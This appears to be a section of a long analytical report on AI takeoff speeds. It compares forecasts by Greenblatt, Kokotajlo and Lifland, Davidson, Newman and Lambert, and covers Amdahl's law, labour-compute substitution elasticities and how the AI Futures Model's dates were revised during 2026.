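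Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he expects it to bring a speed-up of at least 10x, and his best guess is 20x. To allow for the difficulty of coordinating a large staff, he gives AutomatedCorp 50 times as many workers as NormalCorp, but NormalCorp only five times as many as SlowCorp. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would do terribly and AutomatedCorp only slightly better than NormalCorp has to explain why extra research labour stops helping much at about the level that human companies happen to have.

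One possible explanation is that companies have already balanced labour against compute. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where losing nearly all the water ruins the harvest but having a hundred times as much hardly improves it. He doubts the comparison fits AI, because research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012 and researchers have kept finding uses for it.

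A reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* pointed out that the field had years to adapt to this growth. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and too little time for even one ordinary pretraining run. It would fail largely because its methods were developed under different conditions, and AutomatedCorp would have no corresponding advantage. A fairer comparison would place SlowCorp in a world where labour had always been scarce and chips plentiful. Its training runs might finish in a day, and it would have automated much more of the routine tuning. The reader still expected this SlowCorp to be slower than a normal company but could not guess by how much.

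This is a serious objection to the 10x figure, which came from imagining SlowCorp using today's methods. Greenblatt considers something like the fairer version, in which aliens who are 50 times slower than humans and no better than our median researchers wonder what would happen if they sped up to our level. If we can't tell whether we are in the aliens' position, we have little reason to assume that returns collapse just above our level. This weakens the wheat comparison, but it doesn't restore the 10x figure, because we don't know how fast the aliens' research would go.

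Another commenter argued that the scarce resource is experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which have not become more plentiful as compute has grown. Greenblatt answered that AI researchers could aim for a smaller final model, so that more of their experiments would be close to full size. He estimated that this might mean giving up three orders of magnitude of training compute, or a bit more than four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter found the strategy plausible but doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to today's reasoning models.

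AutomatedCorp also describes AI some time after full automation, once developers have made it cheaper to run. Even a 20x speed-up at that point would be little evidence of how long partial automation lasts.

### Crossing the range without a jump

A sharp takeoff does not require a sudden breakthrough. *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, an essay on Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper's blog, replies to Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who found it reassuring that each new model had improved on the last by a fairly predictable amount. The essay agrees that progress has been continuous and expects it to stay so, but argues that it could become much faster once AI matches expert human researchers. Its best guess is that AI able to overpower humanity would follow in less than a year.

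Even on the essay's account, less capable AI would already have sped up research before that point. In Davidson's forecast, AI takes over the remaining human jobs in roughly three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year, according to a summary in Astral Codex Ten (2023).

The uneven abilities that Aschenbrenner expects could also make partial automation end abruptly. By the time AI can do the part of research that is hardest for it, it will already be far better than people at the easier parts. Until then, the hardest part limits the pace of research and much of that ability goes unused, so even a small final improvement in the AI could speed up research a great deal.

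Kokotajlo and Lifland's formula suggests that AI could go from a 1.5x to a 3x multiplier in a year only if this required about two human-pace years of research. This assumes the multiplier rises exponentially, in which case each human-pace year of progress takes almost six months. If going from 1.5x to 5x required four human-pace years, as many as they allow for the next gap, it would take about 1.6 calendar years. The whole transition from 1.5x to superintelligence would then take about 2.4 years, even with all their later multipliers unchanged.

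## The case for a takeoff softened by a few years

Kokotajlo and Lifland's year-long takeoff begins with a superhuman coder that already speeds up research fivefold. People who expect a softer takeoff think AI will take longer to reach that point and that the steps after it will be slower too. They expect AI to take over coding first, and research to speed up only modestly until AI can also choose experiments well enough to do without humans.

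Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have given the most detailed version of this view. In their AI Futures Model of December 2025, more than half of the simulated takeoffs last over three years with Lifland's settings. They have since moved back towards a faster forecast.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson had already built a gradual middle phase into his compute-centric model, in which AI takes about three years to go from 20% to 100% of human work. As the AI Futures Project describes it, he split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, which AI takes over as its effective compute grows. Research effort increases as AI automates tasks and as more compute becomes available for experiments and for running AI workers. The extra effort improves the software, although each improvement takes more effort than the last. Better software raises effective compute, which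 lets AI do more of the tasks.

The length of this climb depends heavily on how much more effective compute AI needs to do 100% of the tasks than to do 20%. If the gap is small, the climb is short. Davidson had to forecast the gap, and he estimated the end point from the computing power it would take to train a human brain. With his settings, AGI arrived in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and newer data move the median arrival date up to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from the research institute Epoch AI, gives 2034. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims to have modelled the period after full automation well.

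### Coding first, then research taste

The AI Futures Model also bases its forecast on effective compute, but its reference point is a benchmark instead of the human brain. Its first stage extends METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, up to the length that the forecasters guess corresponds to an automated coder. An automated coder is an AI that, using 5% of a company's compute, would be as productive as all the company's human coders working without AI.

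In AXRP's *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains why the trend runs over effective compute rather than calendar years. Companies can't keep increasing their compute and research staff at present rates into the 2030s, which would slow progress if nothing else changed, but AI's own help with research would speed it up. He puts about 90% probability on each doubling of task length taking less additional compute than the last, because he thinks AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, at which point its time horizon will be infinite.

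In the second stage, the automated coder develops into a superhuman AI researcher. This milestone is less demanding than the one in the older forecast because it doesn't require great speed or many copies. The length of the stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves.

A shortage of compute for experiments limits the gains from more coding labour much sooner than the gains from better taste in choosing experiments. Lifland recalls that in the model, the research multiplier would level off at about 15x if a company had unlimited coding labour but the same chips and the same taste. Better taste makes each experiment worth more. If AI picks experiments that are five times as valuable, the company gets five times the research effort from the same compute.

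In this model, automated coding could eventually contribute up to 15x, far above the 1.5x to 3x range. The middle phase is slow because AI can't yet do all of the coding and hasn't acquired much taste.

In the third stage, after full automation, the simulations diverge widely. Some reach superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence comes only after compute has grown further.

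### Why the superhuman coder moved five years away

With median settings, the older model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one puts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks the difference down roughly as follows.

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-ups from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
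| Experiment compute included as an input to software progress, alongside labour | 1 year |
| New estimates of other parameters, mostly for the trend in task length | 1 year |

This comparison uses the version of the old model in which task lengths grow faster than exponentially. The plain exponential version gave September 2028, which makes the delay 3.25 years.

The speed-ups are smaller partly because of a correction for diminishing returns. The old model treated a constant research multiplier as a constant acceleration, but the lead from a constant multiplier levels off as improvements get harder to find.

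The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. It assumed that AI halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half of the eventual speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If AI starts with no effect and ends at 5x, the multiplier at the halfway point is 2.2x, well inside the 1.5x to 3x range. The new model's intermediate values are lower. A bug caused about half of the difference, and an optimistic choice of method caused the rest. Lifland says outside critics, including Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, helped him find problems in the old model.

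Only about 0.6 of the five years came from new measurements, which showed slower progress than expected on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The rest came mostly from better reasoning and revised guesses. The correction for diminishing returns is hard to dispute, but the new intermediate speed-ups are more open to question because nobody had good measurements of them in 2025. One of the forecasters, apparently Kokotajlo, told a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog that his own date had moved only from 2027 to 2029, and that he was eager to compare the model with real data on speed-ups before full automation.

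### Can better taste keep research accelerating?

Once AI does all the research, a fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of the research multiplier to take less time than the last. The AI Futures Project asks whether improvements in research taste could achieve this alone, with no new chips and no better coding. If they could, it calls the result a taste-only singularity. The answer depends on three parameters:

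- how much more value the best human researchers get from an experiment than the median researcher at the same company
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
- how much additional research it takes to make software more efficient, as ideas get harder to find

Lifland combines the first two into a number *M*. When software becomes ten times as efficient, the AI's taste improves enough to multiply research effort by 10 to the power *M*. The third parameter is *β*. A tenfold gain in efficiency requires the accumulated stock of research to grow by a factor of 10 to the power *β*. With *S* for software efficiency, *E* for research effort and *R* for the stock of research,

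$$E \propto S^{M}, \qquad R \propto S^{\beta}$$

For *E* to double, *S* has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/M}$, and *R* therefore by a factor of $2^{\beta/M}$. Each doubling takes $2^{\beta/M}$ times as much research as the one before, but the company now does research twice as fast. The time that a doubling takes, relative to the previous one, is

$$b = 2^{\beta/M - 1}$$

Doublings get faster if *M* is larger than *β*. This is the same condition as a returns parameter above 1, with *M*/*β* in place of *r*.

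In the median case, *β* is 0.315 and *M* is 0.248, so *b* is 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The older forecast had a *b* of about 0.7. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings, a 32-fold increase, take about 11 months when *b* is 0.7 and two and a half years when it is 1.2.

The uncertainty is large enough that doublings could get slower or faster. They get faster in 38% of the simulations, and 17% of the simulations are at least as explosive as the older forecast. The median is also close to the threshold, since the doublings would stop getting longer if *M* were just 27% higher.

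The evidence for the three parameters is uneven. The forecasters fit *β* to data on AI progress since the early or mid-2010s. They estimated the gap between median and top researchers mostly by asking people in the field. To estimate how fast AI's research taste improves, they looked at how fast AI had passed through the human range in other skills. This is weak evidence about research taste, which in Lifland's words "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least". Yet this parameter accounts for most of the change between the old and new takeoff forecasts.

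According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland changed his estimates in August 2026 because of a forthcoming evaluation of research taste. He raised the speed of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3 and the ratio between top and median researchers from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo already had 3 for the speed and 4 for the ratio. If *M* is proportional to the speed and to the logarithm of the ratio, as Lifland's description suggests, and everything else stays at the December median, each doubling takes 7% more time than the last on Lifland's new estimates and 11% less on Kokotajlo's. They use the same model, but their different estimates of the speed, which is poorly measured, put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

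### Probabilities for the length of takeoff

The full model also includes growth in compute, so progress can continue to superintelligence even when taste can't sustain the acceleration. Very fast and very slow takeoffs are both less common than in the older forecast. Even so, 38% of the simulations (the same percentage by coincidence) go from superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as fast as the older forecast's median.

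Lifland published two sets of probabilities for the time from automated coder to superintelligence, one straight from the model and one that he adjusted using his judgement. The lower two rows follow from his figures for one and three years.

| Time to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
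| Longer, or never | 57% | 40% |

The model on its own therefore gives little support to a takeoff of one to three years. It puts more than half the probability on a longer takeoff and most of the rest on a sharp one. Lifland's adjustments nearly double the probability in the middle row. He thinks AI would also speed up chip design, chip production and the economy in general, which the model leaves out. These effects are slow to start but could matter a good deal within three years. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move to kinds of research that need less compute. He thinks allowing for unknown mistakes in the model probably favours a slower takeoff, but he gives this less weight.

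In the AXRP interview, published in August 2026 but apparently given before the April update, Lifland put his median at two years and his 80th percentile at about ten. He also warned against estimating the length of takeoff by subtracting one median date from another. His medians at the time were 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years, because both forecasts have long tails of late dates.

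Kokotajlo also moved probability from slower takeoffs to faster ones. He still expected "basically the same sequence of events described in AI 2027", perhaps stretched by a year or two. Sceptics often say that current AI lacks some essential ability, and he found two of their candidates plausible: AI doesn't keep learning on the job as people do, and it needs far more data than people do. But he thought much larger versions of current systems, trained on longer and more varied tasks, might automate nearly all AI research anyway. A company could pool what thousands of deployed agents had learned, give them huge collections of files to work from and update the model often. Research would then speed up so much that better solutions to both problems would soon follow.

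In the model's simulations, a late automated coder tends to come with a slow takeoff, because both happen when each unit of research yields little AI progress. Kokotajlo suspected that the opposite might be true. By a later date companies would own far more chips, and the first methods to reach full automation would probably waste a lot of compute, leaving plenty of easy efficiency gains. No data support this argument or much of the modelling it challenges, and Kokotajlo said he trusted the model less on takeoff speeds than on dates.

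### Shorter forecasts during 2026

The forecast dates began to move earlier again within months. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

By August the METR trend no longer seemed a good enough basis for forecasts, because nobody knew what task length would correspond to an automated coder or how far the trend would bend upwards. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two methods, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and one, which they preferred, based on the coding speed-up. In its simplest form, the second method assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20x for an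 automated coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The extrapolated date depends on the current speed-up. Kokotajlo's evidence for that speed-up ranged from 1.04x, the low end of a METR trial, to 4x, from a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic. With his other two numbers unchanged, starting from 1.04x gives spring 2030, and starting from 4x gives autumn 2027.

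All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. They admitted they might have chosen parameters that confirmed what they already believed, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple calculation before settling on his own. Their final medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. For these dates, they assumed that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

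The same update made the takeoff itself somewhat slower. The model now includes the training run a company needs before it can benefit from improvements to its software, which lowers the chance of the very fastest takeoffs. Halstead also worried that a simplified model might miss steps that have to happen one after another, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between an automated coder and AI at the level of top experts.

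In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little new evidence on takeoff speeds within a year. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3x to 3x plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7x speed-up of overall progress due to AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by that date.

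The whole group now expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Its members give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

If the estimate is right, the middle phase has begun and is going quickly. A 1.7x speed-up of overall progress corresponds to a research multiplier of about 2.4x if software normally contributes half of all progress. The group's calculations use an overall speed-up of 1.2x for May 2026. If AI can do the whole research job by the end of 2027, the move from that 1.2x speed-up to full automation will have taken at most 19 months. It took several years in many of the December simulations.

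Most of the group's simple extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also reran their analysis of the AI Futures Model using only the simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026. The median date among those was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a 1.2x speed-up in May. So a model that produced long takeoffs in December 2025 can produce very short ones with other parameter values. But the filter keeps only runs that were very unlikely under the model, and these may combine several extreme assumptions. The forecasters tried to find out why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

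The new forecast also depends heavily on one report about one company. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2x. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers. On real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's trend implied. These results measure what AI can do unaided, so they count against full automation within a year but don't rule out a large speed-up for people who work with AI.

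Some who share the group's alarm think it has moved too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

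## The case that the speed-up stays small for a long time

AI research could quickly become 2x or 3x faster and then stay at that speed for many years. People who expect something like this think that humans will still have to do some research tasks, that companies can't add computing power for experiments as easily as they can add AI workers, and that large groups of AI agents will waste much of their effort. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that friction typically turns explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but that nobody knows when this would happen to AI research.

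### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If AI takes over a share *p* of the original working time and does that share *s* times as fast as people did, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| Share of the work that AI takes over | AI does it 5x as fast | 20x as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
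| One third | 1.4x | 1.5x | 1.5x |
| Two thirds | 2.1x | 2.7x | 3x |
| Nine tenths | 3.6x | 6.9x | 10x |

Aschenbrenner expected AI that automates more than 90% of research to speed up progress by 3x or more. With 90% automation, AI would need to do its share only about 3.9 times as fast as people to reach 3x. That is slow for a system that could run in millions of copies, so something else must be limiting progress. The last 10% of the tasks may take a third of the time, or the experiments may take as long as before. Aschenbrenner mentions human bottlenecks and the difficulty of coordinating the AI workers, and his "3x or more" may just be a cautious lower bound.

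The law limits the multiplier at a given level of automation but doesn't determine how long that level lasts. If automated work takes no time, the multiplier rises from 1.5x to 3x as the human share of the original work falls from two-thirds to one-third. This takes one year if the human share halves every year, and five years if it halves every five years. If AI instead takes over ten percentage points of the original work each year, the rise to 3x takes 3.3 years, and full automation comes 3.3 years after that. A long middle phase therefore requires AI to be slow to learn the remaining tasks, however good it is at the others.

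### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

Economists know a similar effect as Baumol's cost disease. When one activity becomes much more productive and another doesn't, the second takes up a growing share of labour and spending. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner points out that automating 80% of the work people did in 1800 caused no explosion in growth, because everyone moved to the other 20%. He accepts the economics but replies that a takeoff needs only AI research to be automated, even if people still cut hair by hand.

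Some research tasks are hard to speed up, and how much they slow progress depends on whether extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. For example, a team with unlimited programming help but few people to interpret results might run cleaner experiments that need less interpretation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can only partly substitute for one another. In this model, better AI gets more work out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do.

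Suppose that people move to the tasks AI can't do, which are a share *h* of the total, and that AI labour on the rest is unlimited. In a standard model of this kind, research then speeds up by at most

$$h^{-1/(1-\epsilon)}$$

where *ε* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, a measure of how easily one kind of work can replace another. At *ε* = 0, tasks can't replace one another at all, and the limit is 1/*h*, the same as in Amdahl's law. At *ε* = 0.5, automating a third of the tasks allows 2.25x, two-thirds allows 9x, and 90% allows 100x. Amdahl's law is the pessimistic end of the range, and a little flexibility raises the limit a great deal. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report a lack of data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate and how strongly they would hold progress back.

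### AI 2027 as a bet against Amdahl's law

Steve Newman argues in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers of up to 2,000x are possible only if AI speeds up practically every detail of research. In his experience, Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast. He also thinks the forecast simplifies the work. Besides designing and running experiments, companies collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check models for safety. They will probably also need new kinds of expertise as models become more complex.

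In the discussion below the essay, Newman imagined that AI research consists of 200 activities and that AI helps little with ten of them. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast. Greenblatt replied that a superhuman AI researcher, by definition, can do the whole job at 30 times human speed. Even if it were no better than people at those ten activities, it would do them 30 times as fast, and the limit would rise to 3,000x. Newman accepted that he had misunderstood the milestone. In his follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he still found the very high speed-ups hard to believe but acknowledged that his intuition might be wrong.

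Newman still objected that speed and numbers are of little use if the AI is bad at a task, and that people might have to choose the experiments themselves if many fast agents chose poor ones. Greenblatt replied that such an AI would not yet be a superhuman AI researcher, so Newman was disputing how long it would take to build one. This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement. Both men can accept Amdahl's law and a low multiplier during partial automation, but they differ over whether unassisted humans would need about four years to get from automated coding to automated research, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed, or much longer.

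Newman's general reason for expecting a longer timeline is that complicated projects usually take more time than their planners allow. One of the AI 2027 forecasters agreed this was a reasonable criticism but gave it little weight, because his median date for AGI had moved from about 2060 to about 2031 in three years, and adding time for unexpected delays would have made his earlier forecast worse.

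### Compute as a second input

Even if AI automated every human task, researchers would still have a limited number of chips. In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, Newman points out that automating 80% of engineers' work would not make AI progress five times as fast, because progress also depends on compute and data. How far the speed-up falls short of 5x depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments.

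Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, *σ*. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2% more compute per worker, *σ* is 2. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input sets a limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort *F* as

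$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where *K* is research compute and *L* is research labour. If both equal 1 today, *γ* is compute's present share of research spending. Now let AI make labour unlimited while the chips stay the same. If *σ* is below 1, effort can rise by a factor of at most $\gamma^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$.

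OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, according to a report in The Information that Whitfill cites elsewhere. If all the salaries went to research, *γ* is about 0.59, which gives the following limits.

| Elasticity *σ* | Highest possible gain from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7x |
| 0.7 | 3.4x |
| 0.8 | 8.4x |
| 0.9 | about 120x |
| 1 or more | no limit |

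An elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7 would therefore keep the research speed-up at roughly 1.5x to 3x even if humans had no tasks left. Whitfill and Wu also account for researchers duplicating one another's work, which would lower the limits further.

### What the estimates show

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their basic model gives *σ* = 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. Compute prices fell steeply, and companies shifted so much towards compute that wages became a smaller share of their research costs, as one would expect with substitutes.

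Another version of the estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so it measures how many of those experiments a company can afford. Because the largest models have grown so much, the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, yet companies have spent a larger share of their money on experiments. This version gives a *σ* of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* were zero, extra labour without extra experiments would achieve nothing.

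The data are too thin to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the lower estimate badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and they filled gaps in the wage data from job postings and similar sources.

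In a passage quoted in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Epoch AI cites an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, but adds that it knows of no good estimate for AI research. If the manufacturing figure carries over, it would limit the speed-up to 3.4x, which would support the case for a low multiplier.

It fits the history of AI badly if the scarce input is simply chips. With *σ* at 0.7 and the more than ten-millionfold growth in research compute that Greenblatt points to, researchers in 2012 could have managed less than a millionth of today's research effort, however many of them there were. Yet they made fast progress, so either ideas must have been vastly easier to find or chips must have limited research less than this version assumes. The version in which the scarce input is near-frontier experiments avoids this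 problem, because the largest models of 2012 were tiny and testing ideas at full size took little compute.

The two versions also differ in how long a low multiplier would last. If chips are the scarce input, the limit rises as a company buys more of them, because human researchers alone could make less and less use of each new chip. With *σ* at 0.7, ten times as much research compute and the same human staff, the limit would be about 12x instead of 3.4x. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute in the largest training runs grew about 4x a year over the last decade, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes less than two years. Future increases may take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that significantly upgrading a chip plant takes about two years and that some of the largest data centres take four or five. But if near-frontier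 experiments are the scarce input, more chips may not help at all, since companies use them to train larger models and each experiment then needs more compute. A plateau of many years is therefore much more plausible if useful experiments have to grow along with the models.

Newer work has clarified this dispute but not resolved it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They write that the limited data available suggest an explosion driven by software alone is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list experiment compute among several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour, data, and the compute used to train models and run AI researchers. They ask companies to publish how they divide research spending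 among these inputs, which would allow much better estimates.

Whitfill suggests that *σ* might instead fall as AI labour becomes more plentiful. The easy ways of saving compute would come first, so progress would accelerate for a while before the shortage of experiments began to limit it. A company in that position might appear to be entering a sharp takeoff until shortly before the acceleration stopped.

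### Getting more from the same experiments

Bradbury cites academics, who are numerous but have little compute and contribute little to frontier progress. Their record would be evidence for a low elasticity if lack of compute were the main thing holding them back. Aschenbrenner points to their choice of topics and their lack of inside knowledge as other causes, and he also questions the numbers. Allowing for quality, he thinks there are thousands of academic researchers rather than tens of thousands, perhaps not many more than the laboratories employ. A group roughly the size of the laboratories' staff, with several other disadvantages, is weak evidence about what millions of expert AI researchers would do.

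He also expects AI systems to get far more out of a limited stock of chips than people do, through fewer bugs, smaller experiments and better intuition. He estimates that planned growth in compute would let them run 100,000 GPT-4-scale experiments in a year on a company's training cluster, and that every tenfold gain in efficiency would let them run ten times as many.

Whitfill and Wu's model shows a weakness in that last step. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they make the largest training runs more powerful by the same factor. The number of experiments a company can run near the frontier therefore stays the same unless it stops advancing the frontier. More GPT-4-scale experiments help only if their results still apply to much larger models.

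This makes it important how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large ones. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this, since researchers who can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. Their conclusions don't change if the factor is fixed, but AI that kept improving it would weaken the bottleneck. Aschenbrenner suggests that AI might learn to use the first 1% of training, or a smaller version of the experiment, to predict whether a large experiment will succeed. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, though small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models.

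In his comments on Newman's essay, Greenblatt tries to estimate the gains from better judgement. He guesses that the best researcher at an AI company uses compute about ten times as well as the median one. An AI that exceeded the best researcher by twice that gap, on a logarithmic scale, would use compute 100 times as well as the best researcher. He considers this extrapolation reasonable because he sees no sign that the gains shrink towards the top of the human range. The extrapolation is still a guess about ability that nobody has observed, and it concerns AI well beyond the middle phase. AI with poor judgement might save little compute except by avoiding bugs.

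### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, expects AI to become central to its own development without causing a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that each additional agent and chip brings more repetition and waste, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential. He expects AI to automate engineering and the more routine experiments, but not the work of the best researchers.

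Lambert expects the speed-up to stay small partly because AI agents do best when they have a single number to improve. They can already run experiments that lower a model's prediction error, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful. Good researchers make many ideas work together in one system without weakening its other abilities. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about software that would design neural networks automatically, but that software never changed his job.

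Greenblatt disagreed in the comments on an earlier essay by Lambert at Interconnects. He thought developers could reward AI for research ideas that improved real models, at least at small scale, and train it to predict experimental results. He also said that the field took only about ten years to get from AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to GPT-4, and that the step from automated coding to automated research looks smaller than that. He conceded that much of the progress from AlexNet to GPT-4 came from more compute.

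Lambert's other main objection is that researchers would struggle to make use of hundreds of agents. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose the same solutions. AI managers could take over the planning, but Lambert expects them to have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide and coordinate work as a technology that has to improve as the number of workers grows. It gives Anthropic's teams of agents as an example of an improvement. In the past, this technology has usually kept up with the number of researchers, but that number has never grown as fast as AI could make it grow.

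Lambert also doubts that companies would give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of compute when managers are already competing for it. Greenblatt replied that if those researchers were making fast progress, they would quickly free more compute than they used. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance was already falling by 9x to 40x a year, and their work would speed up that decline. This answer is convincing if the research succeeds, but it gives managers little reason to take the risk beforehand.

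Greenblatt and Lambert held fairly close views of the middle phase. Greenblatt expected full automation of engineering to make software improve 3 to 5 times as fast, and AI as a whole 2 to 4 times as fast. Lambert doubted that the speed-up would reach 5x and thought that large gains in research speed came much more from compute than from ability. But he expected the period of lossy self-improvement to last "a few years", about as long as the middle phase in Aschenbrenner's softer schedule. He differed mainly in seeing no clear route from there to a much faster stage.

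### Practice on real problems

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI research might become fully automated but doubts that superintelligence would soon follow. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies have no way to let it practise most things inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An isolated AI could improve its scores on every available test without getting much better at anything else.

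He thinks coding is the exception because the internet contains the programs themselves, while for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. A model can write well about the strategy of a board game and still play it badly, and no archive records every step of a successful business negotiation. Newman makes a similar point about Waymo's self-driving cars, which have improved over many years of testing on real roads. When Waymo rented a car park in San Francisco, the idle cars began honking at one another at night, which apparently nobody on the development team had foreseen.

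Reed argues that even algorithms that learn from fewer examples won't help where there are no examples at all. Simulations could supply some, but the AI would need to know whether success in a simulation meant success in reality. Even in coding, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. He also thinks some information can't exist in advance, because people reveal what they want by responding to a real product or offer.

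AI could also learn on the job, as people do. Greenblatt expects any AI that can replace the best AI researchers to learn from limited experience about as well as humans can, and so to pick up most new tasks quickly. Reed doubts that developers could create such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Neither has much direct evidence, but people learn unfamiliar jobs without seeing records of every step, so a complete lack of training data can't be an absolute barrier. Even a fast learner would have to wait for the results of a clinical trial or an election.

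Reed's argument would lengthen takeoff at a different point from Lambert's. AI research gives quick feedback, as Chan and colleagues point out, because agents can test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress. The research multiplier could therefore rise above 3x even if Reed is right. Software could improve ten times as fast while AI's skills in business, medicine or politics improved only as fast as companies put it to work there. Superintelligence, in the sense of much better performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, would not arrive until those skills caught up. The length of the delay would depend partly on the middle phase, since companies that spend several years selling partly automated systems throughout the economy can collect much of the missing experience before research becomes fully automatic.

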